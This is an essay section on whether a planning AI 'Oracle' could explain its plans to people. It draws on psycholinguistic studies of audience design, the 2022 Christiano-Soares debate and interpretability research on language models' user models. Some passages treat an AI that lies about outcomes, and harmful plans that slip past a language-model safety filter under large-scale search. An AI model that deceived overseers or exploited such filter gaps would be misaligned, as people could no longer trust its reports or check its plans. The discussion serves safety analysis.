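If speakers take their listeners into account from the start, their descriptions should not rely on things only they know. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, tested this by having people describe figures to a listener who could sometimes see less than they could. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Pragmatics > Common Ground* illustrates the design with a speaker who has to describe a triangle while also seeing a smaller one. Calling the first one "the large triangle" makes sense if both people can see the smaller one, but if only the speaker can see it, the listener has nothing to compare the large one with.

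Speakers who could take their time relied on the second figure more when the listener could see it too. Under time pressure, that difference disappeared. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say from their own point of view and then check the plan against the information they share with the listener, and that hurrying them cuts this check short.

Evidence that speakers adjust to their listeners late, and only when they have time, is often cited against the idea that speakers reason about listeners. But it only counts against the version in which they always do so from the start. If a speaker drafts a sentence, notices that her listener won't follow it and changes it, she has still chosen her words by their predicted effect.

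A study of speakers who had every reminder they could need is more awkward for Yudkowsky's suggestion. In *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) sat pairs of Dutch students at a table with four figures on it. The speaker hid one figure from her partner and then described one of the other three. Those three always had different shapes, so "the triangle" was enough to identify one. If she said "the small triangle" because the hidden figure was a large triangle, the researchers counted this as a leak of private information.

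In the first experiment, with 90 pairs, one group of speakers had to mark, before every description, which three figures their partner could see. Speakers with this reminder leaked in 45% of their descriptions, compared with 50% for speakers without it. In the second experiment, with 103 pairs, the reminder was harder to ignore because speakers moved cards on the table itself and the experimenter referred to the partner by name. Speakers leaked 28% of the time with the reminder and 32% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

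Despite the leaks, every listener in both experiments picked out every target correctly, so speakers had little reason to trim their descriptions. In the first experiment, 59 of the 90 speakers settled on one formula and used it on all 40 turns. Many of the leaks also involved colour. In the second experiment, speakers without a reminder leaked colour on nearly half of the turns where it could give something away, but size on only about one in six. People tend to mention colours even when nobody needs them, so much of what looks like forgetting the listener may be habit.

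An earlier experiment that Damen and colleagues describe is harder to explain away, because the speakers knew what their listeners couldn't see and had a reason to hide it. The listener could earn extra points by guessing the hidden figure, and the experimenters told the speaker not to let that happen. Speakers still gave it away by mentioning size. In a follow-up, speakers did this more when they were more motivated to keep the secret, probably because trying to hide something keeps it in mind.

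One explanation for this is that people use their own minds as a default model of everyone else's and correct it only when they have to. People are so alike that a speaker who asks herself whether she would understand a sentence gets roughly the right answer for her neighbour too. Egocentric speech is a poor model for an Oracle because a superhuman planner that judged its reports by whether it would understand them itself might accept something like AIXI's million-bit printout.

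### Adapting without keeping track

Psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that people in conversation can adapt to each other with hardly any reasoning about what the other knows. In their theory, hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to use. If one person calls a piece of furniture a sofa, the other becomes more likely to say "sofa" than "couch". As their words converge, their understanding of what they are discussing does too. They call this process interactive alignment and consider it largely automatic.

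Ordinary memory could explain even the speech habits people have with particular partners. In work by Horton, described on a University of Edinburgh page, people retrieved a word more easily when they were with the partner they associated it with. A speaker who says "banjo" to one friend and "that guitar thing" to another may just be saying what each friend brings to mind.

Later work that builds on Pickering and Garrod's ideas gives prediction a larger role. *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* assumes that people predict both their own utterances and their partners'. A speaker who can predict what her partner is about to say has at least some of what she would need to predict what he would understand, though the two predictions are different.

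Studying people with amnesia can help separate automatic adaptation to a listener from deliberate adaptation. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* (Clough, Hilverman and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 healthy people with four patients who had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for conscious memories of facts and events. Everyone explained how to tie a shoelace, make coffee, heat up leftovers and change a light bulb, first to the experimenter and half an hour later to an imaginary eight-year-old whose photograph was on a screen.

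The patients didn't use significantly more words or steps for the child, but they made nearly five more gestures per 100 words. A follow-up analysis estimated that the healthy speakers used about 45% more words for the child and the patients about 20% more, though the patients' increase could easily have been due to chance. Clough and colleagues suggest that the patients couldn't imagine a child's knowledge well enough to change what they said.

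Four patients are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the difference between the two groups' speech wasn't significant. Three of the patients also each gave the child at least one safety warning, such as not to touch the hot bulb. But in earlier work that Clough and colleagues review, patients with amnesia did shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds of a game with the same partner, and went back to longer ones with someone new. So people can apparently build up habits suited to a listener without being able to recall the conversations that produced them. It may be harder for them to work out the needs of a listener they have never dealt with.

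Listeners also help, so speakers have to predict less. Clark and Krych (2004) contrast theories in which speakers design their utterances alone with those that treat speaking as a joint activity. A speaker can say the first thing that comes to mind, watch for a frown and try again. *All P's or mixed vegetables?* suggests an exercise to show how much speakers rely on this feedback. If you stop nodding and saying "uh-huh", the person talking to you will usually begin to falter. The paper also points out that most experiments on speaking don't use natural conversation, so they may underestimate how well people adapt as they talk.

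An Oracle could also use feedback, as Karnofsky's question-answering tool would. A speaker can learn from feedback that an explanation has failed, but usually needs some idea of what the listener missed to choose a better one.

### Speakers who do adapt

It is easy to show that people say different things to experts and novices, but harder to show that they do it by thinking about the listener. *Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) called for stricter rules of evidence on this question, because whatever knowledge a speaker shares with her listener, she also has herself. If she uses a name that both of them know, she may have considered what the listener knows, or she may just have said the first name that came to her.

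Achim, Fossard and colleagues (2015), in *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge*, dealt with this problem by comparing only films that the speaker had seen. Forty French speakers presented ten film characters to a woman in her twenties so that she could put her own set of pictures in order. A woman of that age would very likely know some of the characters, such as Harry Potter, but might well not know others, such as Don Vito Corleone from *The Godfather*. Nobody told the speakers which ones she knew.

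On average, speakers gave 2.29 pieces of information about a character the listener probably didn't know and 1.79 about one she probably did. They named unfamiliar characters less often (47% versus 65%) and described their appearance more often (55% versus 36%). These figures cover only what speakers said before the listener asked for more. People who did better on a separate test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or feel, adjusted the amount of information more (correlation 0.47).

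This is the most direct support here for Yudkowsky's suggestion, because the speakers had to make a new guess about what she knew for each character. But it is a correlation in a small study with ten characters, and it doesn't show when the speakers made those guesses. The differences were weaker in the first thing speakers said about each character, so the speakers could have planned the extra details from the start or added them after a check of the kind Horton and Keysar proposed.

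Whether speakers use their own view or the listener's also depends on how simple the task is. Rogers and Fay (2016), in *Stick or Switch*, cite an experiment on describing locations, where speakers took the other person's left and right into account on 90% of turns with an imaginary partner and 81% with a real one. Their own task used abstract shapes, one of which looked like an arrow to one person and like a nun or Darth Vader to others. Participants first described each shape for themselves, then saw their addressee's description and wrote a new one for him. They switched to the addressee's description 43% of the time and kept or expanded their own 38% of the time.

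In a second experiment, 112 people had to choose between their own description and the addressee's, and they chose their own 67% of the time. Their choices closely followed how informative they judged the descriptions to be. They kept their own 87% of the time when they rated only theirs as clear enough for a newcomer, and 23% of the time when they rated only the addressee's that way. Rogers and Fay conclude that people compare the descriptions and use the one that seems more informative. If so, many apparently egocentric speakers were trying to choose the description that would work better, but predicted badly because they overrated their own. However, participants rated the descriptions after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

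Van Deemter, Krahmer and colleagues (2016) write in *Models of Reference* that audience design isn't all-or-nothing, and that many researchers had moved on from asking whether speakers are cooperative or egocentric to asking what information speakers use. They also quote a proposal that people's records of what others know are probably fairly simple. For Yudkowsky's suggestion, this means that people do use consequentialist reasoning about listeners when they have time and a reason to, but rely on habit, memory and feedback much of the rest of the time.

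### Turning the reasoning into a habit

In *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, White, Mu and Goodman (2020) built a small artificial speaker to show how reasoning about a listener could become a habit.

Their speaker plays a game in which it and a listener see the same three images. Only the speaker knows which image is the target, and it has to produce a message that lets the listener pick out the target. One version of the game used coloured shapes and a vocabulary of 15 words. The other used patches of colour and descriptions written by people, with a vocabulary of about 1,400 words.

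The researchers began by training a neural network as a listener. It learned from examples of targets and descriptions to give each image a probability of being the one described. Then they froze it, so that it could not change any further. A second network, the speaker, received the three images and produced a message. The frozen listener read the message and made its guess, and the researchers scored the result:

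$$\text{loss}(u) = -\log L(t \mid I, u) + C(u)$$

Here $L(t \mid I, u)$ is the probability that the listener gives the target $t$ among the images $I$ after reading the message $u$, and $C(u)$ is a penalty for length. Leaving length aside, the loss is 0.69 when the listener gives the target a probability of 50%, and about 0.05 when it gives 95%. Because the listener is also a network, the researchers could calculate how small changes to the speaker would alter the listener's guess, and make the changes that improved it. This requires an approximation because words don't vary smoothly. They repeated the process over thousands of games.

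After training, the speaker no longer needed the listener. Given three new images, it produced a message directly, without simulating a listener or comparing alternatives. White and colleagues call this an amortised speaker, and compared it with several other speakers. They measured success with separate listener networks trained on different data, so a speaker couldn't do well just by exploiting the quirks of one listener.

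| Speaker | Uses a listener in training | Uses a listener while speaking | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the target and ignores the other images | No | No | 73% on shapes, 67% on colours |
| Learns only from right or wrong guesses | Yes, as a score | No | About the same on shapes, failed to learn on colours |
| Amortised | Yes, in detail | No | Close to full RSA on shapes, 94% on colours |
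| Picks the best of five candidate messages | No | Yes | Slightly below full RSA on shapes, above human descriptions on colours |
| Full RSA | No | Yes, for every possible message | Highest on shapes, infeasible on colours |

The amortised speaker could be compared with full RSA only on the shapes, because the colour game allowed far too many messages to check. On the shapes, it came close to full RSA and was much faster. It also named both colour and shape more often when the listener needed both. On the colours, it had the highest score of any speaker tested, including the people who wrote the original descriptions, although a network judged them all.

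So reasoning about a listener can happen during training instead of at run time. This makes understandable speech weaker evidence that a speaker is modelling its listener as it talks. The amortised speaker still depended on a listener, because it learned from the frozen network's responses. White and colleagues also trained a speaker with the same structure to imitate human descriptions, with no listener involved, and it communicated less well. Their networks were tiny, so that result shows little about how much a far larger system could learn about readers by imitating text.

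As the amortised speaker got better at steering the listener, its messages also became less like ordinary English, which White and colleagues call language drift. They couldn't say whether its unusual phrases were creative or would just confuse people, because they didn't test them on people. Other listener networks interpreted the phrases correctly, but networks trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. An Oracle trained to satisfy a model of its readers could similarly drift towards explanations that work on the model but puzzle actual readers.

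### Messages unlike any in training

An Oracle's most valuable plans would be the ones nobody has thought of, so its explanations would often have to go beyond its training. White and colleagues tested this in a modest way. They left one colour, one shape or a few combinations, such as red circles, out of the training games, then used them as targets. The amortised speaker came closest to full RSA and did much better than the speaker that had learned by imitation, so it had learned more than a list of memorised answers.

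But a red circle is a new combination of familiar parts, in a game with the same rules and the same kind of listener. Many of an Oracle's plans might be new in only this way. An untried hospital schedule still consists of nurses, rooms and hours, so a system with good habits for explaining schedules could probably explain it too. But if a plan depends on a regularity nobody has a concept for, training has had no chance to reinforce a phrase for it, because no phrase has ever conveyed it to a reader.

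Training also needs a listener that reacts as people would. The frozen network could stand in for people in White and colleagues' game because the researchers had thousands of examples of people describing colours, but nobody has examples of people understanding plans that no person has conceived. Developers could test explanations on real readers, but only for plans the Oracle has already produced, and the next plan may be strange in a different way.

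White and colleagues accept that speakers may still need to reason fully about their listeners in highly novel situations. They suggest a speaker that relies on habits in familiar cases and goes back to simulating the listener in unfamiliar ones. The human evidence loosely fits this, since the patients with amnesia adapted to partners they had practised with but had more trouble with an imaginary child. An Oracle built this way would explain routine plans without reasoning about its readers at run time, but would reason about them when it had something surprising to tell them.

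## Did language models show that the argument was wrong?

When Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in 2012, no machine could hold a sensible conversation about a plan. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could discuss almost anything in fluent English, even though nobody had written it a formula for "understandable". Some people concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong about how hard it would be for a machine to explain itself.

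The most direct argument about this took place in 2022, in the comments below a blog post. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger (2022), defended the record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They complained that people kept saying that MIRI's predictions had failed without asking what MIRI had predicted. GPT-3, for example, could give the approved answers to simple word problems about ethics, but they said they had never thought that was the hard part.

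Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, partly agreed. But he thought Yudkowsky had been wrong about some things, and cited the 2012 comment about the planning Oracle as one example.

### Christiano's case

Christiano first considered the example of the overwritten music collection, which he thought only made sense if any AI weak enough to be safe would have trouble predicting or explaining which consequences matter to people. GPT-3 was weak, and in his view it already understood what people care about well enough to serve as a filter. A planner could produce its long list of consequences, and the language model could pick out the ones a person would want to hear about.

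Such a filter could supply the importance weights that a programmer would otherwise have to enter in a table by hand, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can infer them. That removes much of the practical difficulty in Yudkowsky's example, but not the problem of how to word the warning.

Yudkowsky had treated an Oracle that doesn't modify itself, and whose thoughts people can read or translate, as a lot to ask for. Christiano replied that by 2022 everyone was building "non-self-modifying Oracles that can explain the consequences of their plans". A language model doesn't rewrite its own program while it answers, and if it suggests a plan, it can also predict the results. He thought these models could explain the consequences of their plans insofar as they understood them.

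Christiano conceded that it "still seems pretty plausible" that using language is hard without reasoning internally about what people will understand. This is the central claim of the 2012 comment, so he and Yudkowsky may not have disagreed about it. He disagreed with the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it, that an Oracle able to explain itself was a remote prospect. Language models had apparently learned whatever they needed from text.

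A language model that explains its plans by modelling its reader is consistent with the claim that an Oracle must model its listeners, but it is evidence against the idea that machines would learn to do this late and with great difficulty.

Christiano also argued that people who would count a defect in today's AI as support for a prediction about powerful AI have to count the defect's absence against the prediction. Today's systems mostly don't make plans with consequences they can't explain, so this is evidence against the prediction that powerful AI will. That evidence should count for more as systems get closer to the power the prediction is about.

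### Soares's reply

Soares was not much persuaded, because he didn't think current explanations were impressive in the way that mattered and didn't expect them to generalise. He readily agreed that GPT-3 could handle the burning house and the music. He had taken that example to be about how hard it is to specify exactly what you want, and he now expected AIs to learn a pretty good concept of what people want without much trouble.

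Soares meant a different kind of understanding, the kind that lets a good engineer look at a puzzle and give the solution, or a good programmer read a large, faulty program and propose a fix that depends on some subtle behaviour of the whole system. He doubted that an AI could do either before it was close to being able to do the core work of engineering or programming. The dangerous competence therefore comes with the ability to plan. A system has to be able to think of a very good plan before it can explain one, and by then it may be dangerous whether or not it talks well. A weak system's fluency in describing its weak plans is little evidence about how dangerous a much better planner would be.

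This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about how progress works. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the main defender of the gradual view, although he gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in what AI can do. On the gradual view, today's systems are earlier versions of the ones that will matter, so their behavior is evidence about how later systems will behave. Soares expected progress to cross thresholds. In his view, natural selection had pushed humans past some point that chimpanzees never reached, after which other processes drove much of the improvement, and he thought AI could go through similar abrupt changes.

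Another commenter gave a more concrete version of the doubt. A robot can tell you that it will put the red block on the blue cylinder, and a language model can explain its answer to a reading comprehension question. But the commenter expected that if you asked for a tax policy, with the costs and benefits of its features, most of the thoughts behind the answer would be opaque or hard to capture in sentences.

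A current chatbot easily passes this test if we take it literally, because it can write a readable tax proposal in under a minute. But it can assemble that proposal from arguments economists have already put into words. The commenter's worry applies better to a system that has compared millions of tax schedules on a simulated population and found one that beats everything economists have suggested. If someone asks that system why the top rate should start at a certain income, the true answer might be a huge number of comparisons, like Deep Blue's search tree.

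### What one success is worth

Christiano and Soares agreed that language models were some evidence against MIRI's views, but not on how much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why they could differ. Let $H$ be the claim that powerful planners will find it hard to explain their plans, and let $E$ be the observation that the language models of 2022 explain theirs fairly well. Then

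$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction compares how strongly each side expected the success. Suppose you start out 80% confident in $H$, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that you would expect the success with 90% probability if $H$ were false. How far you should move then depends on how likely you thought the success would be if $H$ were true:

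| Chance of success if $H$ is true | Confidence in $H$ after a success | Confidence in $H$ after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 60% | 73% | 94% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who was 80% confident in the argument should drop to 31% if they had been sure that no early AI would explain itself, but only to 73% if they had thought an early AI could easily either explain itself or not. Soares's description of his own view roughly fits the second case. He wrote that he was uncertain about what would happen before the end, and that for all he knew language models might stop improving that day.

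The bottom row is for people who think language models have no bearing on powerful planners. For them, a model that explains itself well doesn't weaken the argument, but they also can't cite the failures of today's systems as support for it. Christiano asked Soares a related question about AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program that can't explain its moves. He asked whether Soares wanted to predict that this inability would be fundamentally hard to fix, and Soares's next reply didn't address the question.

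Soares said he still lost "a few Bayes points each day" to Christiano's models, meaning that they assigned somewhat higher probabilities to what happened. Small losses like these can add up. If there were ten independent successes, each 1.5 times as likely if $H$ is false, 80% confidence in $H$ would fall to about 6%. But the successes aren't independent. Once GPT-3 can explain a plan, nearly everyone expects its successor to manage it too. If each success were only 1.05 times as likely if $H$ is false, ten of them would lower the 80% to about 71%. Christiano was right that each bit of progress should count for something, but a new model that explains the same sort of plan slightly better may count for very little.

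He also complained that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's view "until the end of days". That seems fair, since people can judge an argument only by its reasoning if its predictions don't differ from those of other views before then. Soares partly answered this by suggesting that people describe an experiment to him and ask for his prediction before telling him the result. He said he had been making this offer since 2015 and that hardly anyone had accepted.

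### What MIRI had expected

So it matters how firmly Yudkowsky and his colleagues had predicted that machines would be bad at language. In the 2012 comment, he called getting an AI to understand human language "a very hard problem". Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) includes a stronger hint from 2010. When someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, Yudkowsky answered "Well said."

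Barnett also quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would have the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science. Bensinger called this an update to some of their models. Soares and Bensinger grant that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might go. Soares recalled that at a conference in January 2015 he put the chance that deep learning would go "all the way" at between 10% and 40%.

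This belongs near the top row of the table. Machines learned to use language well earlier than they expected. That should mostly change their belief about timing, and the case for $H$ depends only partly on that belief. An Oracle with alien concepts and a million consequences to report has the same trouble selecting and explaining them whether machines learn English in 2020 or 2050. The early arrival does undermine Yudkowsky's suggestion that talking would itself be a major obstacle.

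Barnett wanted a larger concession. His point was about the task of writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person would, which MIRI's researchers had described as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, wouldn't make that mistake, and people can ask it whether an outcome is good. Barnett warned readers that he was not claiming MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values. That is a separate matter, because an AI that understood people's values but kept silent or lied would be useless for telling good outcomes from bad ones.

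For a planning Oracle, this is Christiano's filter with a better model. In the discussion that followed, Soares denied that even ordinary people can pick out concepts in a form that a superintelligent optimiser could safely maximise. Rare mistakes by the filter matter because a planner searches through many plans. Suppose a language model catches 9,999 out of every 10,000 harmful plans. A person who thinks up ten plans will probably never see it fail. If a planner considers a million harmful plans, about a hundred will get past the filter, and the planner may well prefer one of those, since plans that ignore some harm often score better on everything else. GPT-4's good judgement about ordinary outcomes is therefore strong evidence that machines can learn what people want to hear about, but much weaker evidence that they would flag the hidden flaw in a plan selected by a huge search.

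### Words as traces of thought

In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI published in the same month as the exchange, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for doubting imitation. He argued that human words only trace the thoughts behind them. People never write down most of their thinking, so it can't go into any training data. A surgeon writes in her notes that she stopped and tied off a vessel, but not how she noticed that something looked wrong. He concluded that it is hard, and probably impossible, to build a powerful system purely by imitating what people write, unless the system is powerful enough to contain an inner intelligence that figures the humans out. He added that such a system is no longer really working as an imitation of human thought.

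If he was right, a language model that explains things well enough would contain something that reasons about people, and Christiano's examples would support the 2012 comment as much as they count against it. But the exception also makes the claim hard to test from a model's outputs, because a model that failed to imitate people's reasoning would fit the main claim and one that succeeded would fit the exception. Only evidence about what happens inside the model can distinguish an inner intelligence from a very large stock of habits, like those of the small speaker model that White and colleagues trained to describe colours.

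Yudkowsky also addresses Oracles more directly in *AGI Ruin*, claiming that if you can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions before it takes them, the AI is much weaker than humans in that domain. Requiring such full understanding before acting on a plan would be too strict. Nobody understands all the effects of a new drug, but regulators still approve drugs after trials have answered their most important questions. Even so, his claim suggests a reason not to be reassured by language models, whose plans may be easy to explain because they are mostly the kind that people come up with.

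### Programming as a test

Soares did say he would be surprised if programming tools like Copilot improved smoothly until they could program complex projects like Twitter with no human help. In 2022, Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Soares didn't think language models could get to fully automatic programming or engineering. He suspected that Christiano saw these skills as points on one scale, and so saw every step along it as evidence against MIRI's view. Soares thought the later skills were different in kind.

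Programming also provides evidence that machines, at least those built so far, don't think in alien concepts. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky had often argued that an AI would be far better at programming than people because people lack a "codic cortex", a part of the brain that would do for code what the visual cortex does for sight. Such a machine might see patterns in software that no programmer could follow. But Christiano pointed out that existing systems learned to write code with much the same styles and tools as humans. They use programming languages people designed, and programmers can usually read the result.

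By 2026, coding tools could work through large collections of files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, described porting Bun with AI. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or another kind of machine. A person couldn't port a large program by copying familiar snippets, and presumably an AI couldn't either, so this case is evidence against the prediction that language models would stall at small tasks.

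It still falls short of the event that Soares said would surprise him. People supervised the work, so it wasn't fully automatic. The AI also started from existing code, which matters a good deal because running the old version settles thousands of questions about what the new version should do, and anyone can run the two side by side and look for differences. A team starting a new Twitter has no such reference. It has to decide what the product should do and then find out which of those decisions were mistakes.

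For the same reason, we learn little about explanation from the port. If both versions give the same output on every test, the supervisors have good grounds to accept a change without knowing why the AI made it, much as they could accept a proof checked by Lean without understanding it.

A commenter on the 2022 exchange made a bolder forecast than either Christiano or Soares, predicting that approaches based on chain of thought would scale to at least human-level general AI, mainly through more computing power and not through new insights from the AIs themselves. So far the direction looks right. Since 2024, developers have trained their strongest models to write long chains of thought before they answer, which has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. Whether this approach has led or will lead to human-level general intelligence depends partly on what people mean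 by that term.

*Foom & Doom 1* argues that there is a much more powerful and fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models are not the main route to machines that far outplan people. If so, those machines may not talk as easily as today's models do. That would put language models in the bottom row of the table. The position is coherent, but it depends on a prediction about a technique that nobody has seen, and meanwhile language models keep getting better at things that critics expected to be hard for them.

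Soares added a harder test in 2023, during the discussion of Barnett's post. He suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, or on text that excludes everything written by people who work on AI risk, and then asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to produce the indirect answers that researchers have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. The idea behind the test is good because it separates reaching a new idea from repeating one that someone has already stated.

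### A planner far ahead of its readers

Most of the evidence about explanation also lacks this separation. A language model may contain far more information about medicine, law and scheduling than a hospital director knows, but when it suggests a new schedule to her, it still explains a familiar kind of plan in familiar terms.

The schedule would test Yudkowsky's argument only if it beat the best that experts can do by a wide margin and the experts couldn't work out why on their own. The planner would then have to explain the schedule well enough for them to predict things it hadn't told them, such as what would go wrong if two nurses called in sick. It wouldn't be enough for the director to find the explanation clear, because a fluent model can produce a clear and plausible story that has nothing to do with why the schedule works.

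## Do language models carry a model of their reader?

A chatbot might explain a new hospital schedule clearly because it has learned what clear explanations look like, without representing anything about the director who reads it. In that case, Yudkowsky's central premise, that choosing understandable statements requires predicting what people will make of them, would be false. If the chatbot does represent what the director knows, the example is consistent with the premise, though training would have produced the model of the listener without anyone designing it.

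Psychologists mostly have to infer what goes on in a speaker's head from what she says. Researchers can read every activation in a language model and change any of them while it is answering, so they can test more directly whether it carries a model of its reader.

### How a chatbot could fit its words to a reader

Suppose a nurse and an accountant both ask a chatbot why the new schedule moves the blood tests to Tuesday, and each gets an explanation that suits them.

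A chatbot may have no model of its listener. A nurse and an accountant each write in the language of their profession, and the chatbot can match that style, much as people in conversation pick up each other's words, without tracking what either of them knows.

The chatbot may instead use a listener model automatically, without comparing alternative explanations. Its activations would contain an estimate of who is asking, and that estimate would push the explanation towards shifts or towards costs. We can write this as $m = g(a^*, z)$, where $m$ is the explanation, $a^*$ is the plan, $z$ is the estimate of the reader, and $g$ is the function the network has learned. We would expect this if training had turned reasoning about readers into a habit.

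The chatbot may also explicitly compare several things it could tell the accountant and pick the one with the best predicted effect on him. Only a chatbot that does this is reasoning about its reader at run time.

These hypotheses predict different results:

| What researchers do | No listener model | Automatic listener model | Explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look in the activations for what the reader knows | They find only what the words of the conversation give away | They find an estimate of the reader | They find an estimate, and predicted reactions to several possible messages |
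| Change that estimate but leave the conversation alone | There is nothing to change | The explanation changes | The explanation changes |
| Stop the model from writing a chain of thought | The explanation fits as well as before | It fits about as well as before | It fits worse |

The last row works only if the search happens in the chain of thought. A network could in principle compare candidate messages within its activations, in which case turning off the written reasoning would make no difference.

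### What a probe can show

The usual way to look for an estimate of the reader is with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one fact from a model's activations. Researchers freeze the language model, run it on many conversations where they know the answer (say, whether the user is a novice), and record the activations $h$. The probe then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

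is close to 1 for novices and close to 0 for everyone else. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

A probe can predict a user's age from a language model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. If a user mentions her grandchildren, the activations will reflect the word "grandchildren", and the probe can learn that people who use it tend to be older. The language model may never have inferred her age. This is why careful studies compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words.

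A model may draw a conclusion that doesn't affect its answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe was 96% accurate at telling which of two logical conclusions was valid and which the researchers had sabotaged, but this information was lost at the last step before the model's answer. Similarly, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, clearly encodes the user's age but is poor at acknowledging it or acting on it.

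To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) writes the result of such an experiment as $p(y \mid x;\, h \leftarrow h')$, the probability of output $y$ given the same input $x$, with the activations $h$ replaced by $h'$. If the output changes in the way the new activations would suggest, the activations affect the answer.

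### Who the model takes the user to be

Researchers first looked for representations of users' personal traits. A 2024 project used probes to find a user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, and displayed the estimates on a dashboard where users could correct them. *What Kind of User Are You* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Chen, 2025) built on this work by separately measuring how a user's traits change the model's internal representation of the user and how changes to that representation alter the answer.

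A model's estimate of a user can be wrong, so a probe that correctly predicts who the user is may miss what the model will act on. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines what a model's answers assume about the user. If someone asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it is assuming the user lives in Japan. The researchers trained a second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. On real conversations, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the first model directly. The decoder matched the gender implied by the first model's later answers 73% of the time, so it predicted the model's assumption better than the user's actual gender.

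Activations from a single middle layer of the network were often enough to read an estimate, but Choi and colleagues could reliably change the model's behaviour only with a decoder that used all the layers.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained one method to do both. They showed a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether he was well off. Then they compressed the model's activations into a list of 128 numbers, $v$, and added it to the activations of a second copy that had never seen the conversation:

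$$v = A\,h_{\text{first}}, \qquad h'_{\text{second}} = h_{\text{second}} + B\,v$$

They adjusted the tables of numbers $A$ and $B$ until the second copy gave nearly the same answers about the user as the first. The second copy's only information about the user was $v$, so $v$ had to contain the first copy's estimate of the user.

Editing $v$ in Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's answer about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a change of the same size to the raw activations and 13% for a random change. Edits also affected what the model wrote. In one example, lowering the user's estimated income led it to recommend cheaper travel. Because the conversation stayed the same, this is strong evidence against the idea that models have no listener model. But the edits were not very precise, since they also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time on average.

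Holmov and colleagues also found a problem with much of the earlier work, including the 2024 dashboard, which used artificial cues to tell the model about users. They trained probes on prompts in which users more or less announced their traits. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight, but about 0.4 on the estimates that models formed in ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on those estimates. High accuracy on role-played users may therefore show mainly that the model can register traits that users announce.

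None of this work directly examines what a user understands. Of the 13 user traits Holmov and colleagues studied, education level and sophistication of reasoning come closest to what an explainer needs to know. *Mind Modeling* (2026) distinguishes recording a user's stable traits from forming and updating hypotheses about what she currently believes, wants and knows. For example, an Oracle could know that the director has a degree without knowing whether she thinks the laboratory is busy on Tuesdays.

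### What other people believe

The false-belief task is the standard test of whether someone can represent another person's beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk and a co-worker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. To say what Noor thinks is in the jug, a model has to distinguish her belief from the truth.

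The researchers trained probes on attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from one word to another. In Mistral-7B, many heads indicated what was really in the jug. Most were no better than guessing about what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers got it right more than 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then pushed those activations in the direction that stood for "Noor believes this, and it is false". The models had to choose between two answers:

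| Model | Right when she saw the swap | Right when she missed it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B after the change | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B after the change | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Before the change, Mistral did worse than chance when Noor missed the swap, because it usually answered with what was really in the jug. The change nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions. Pushing in random directions did almost nothing, so the representation seems to affect the model's answers. Directions found with this task also helped Mistral on two others, including predicting what Noor would do next.

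DeepSeek got many more false-belief stories right but fewer of the others, and its score on both versions barely moved. The change may only have made it more likely to answer that Noor was mistaken, whether or not she was.

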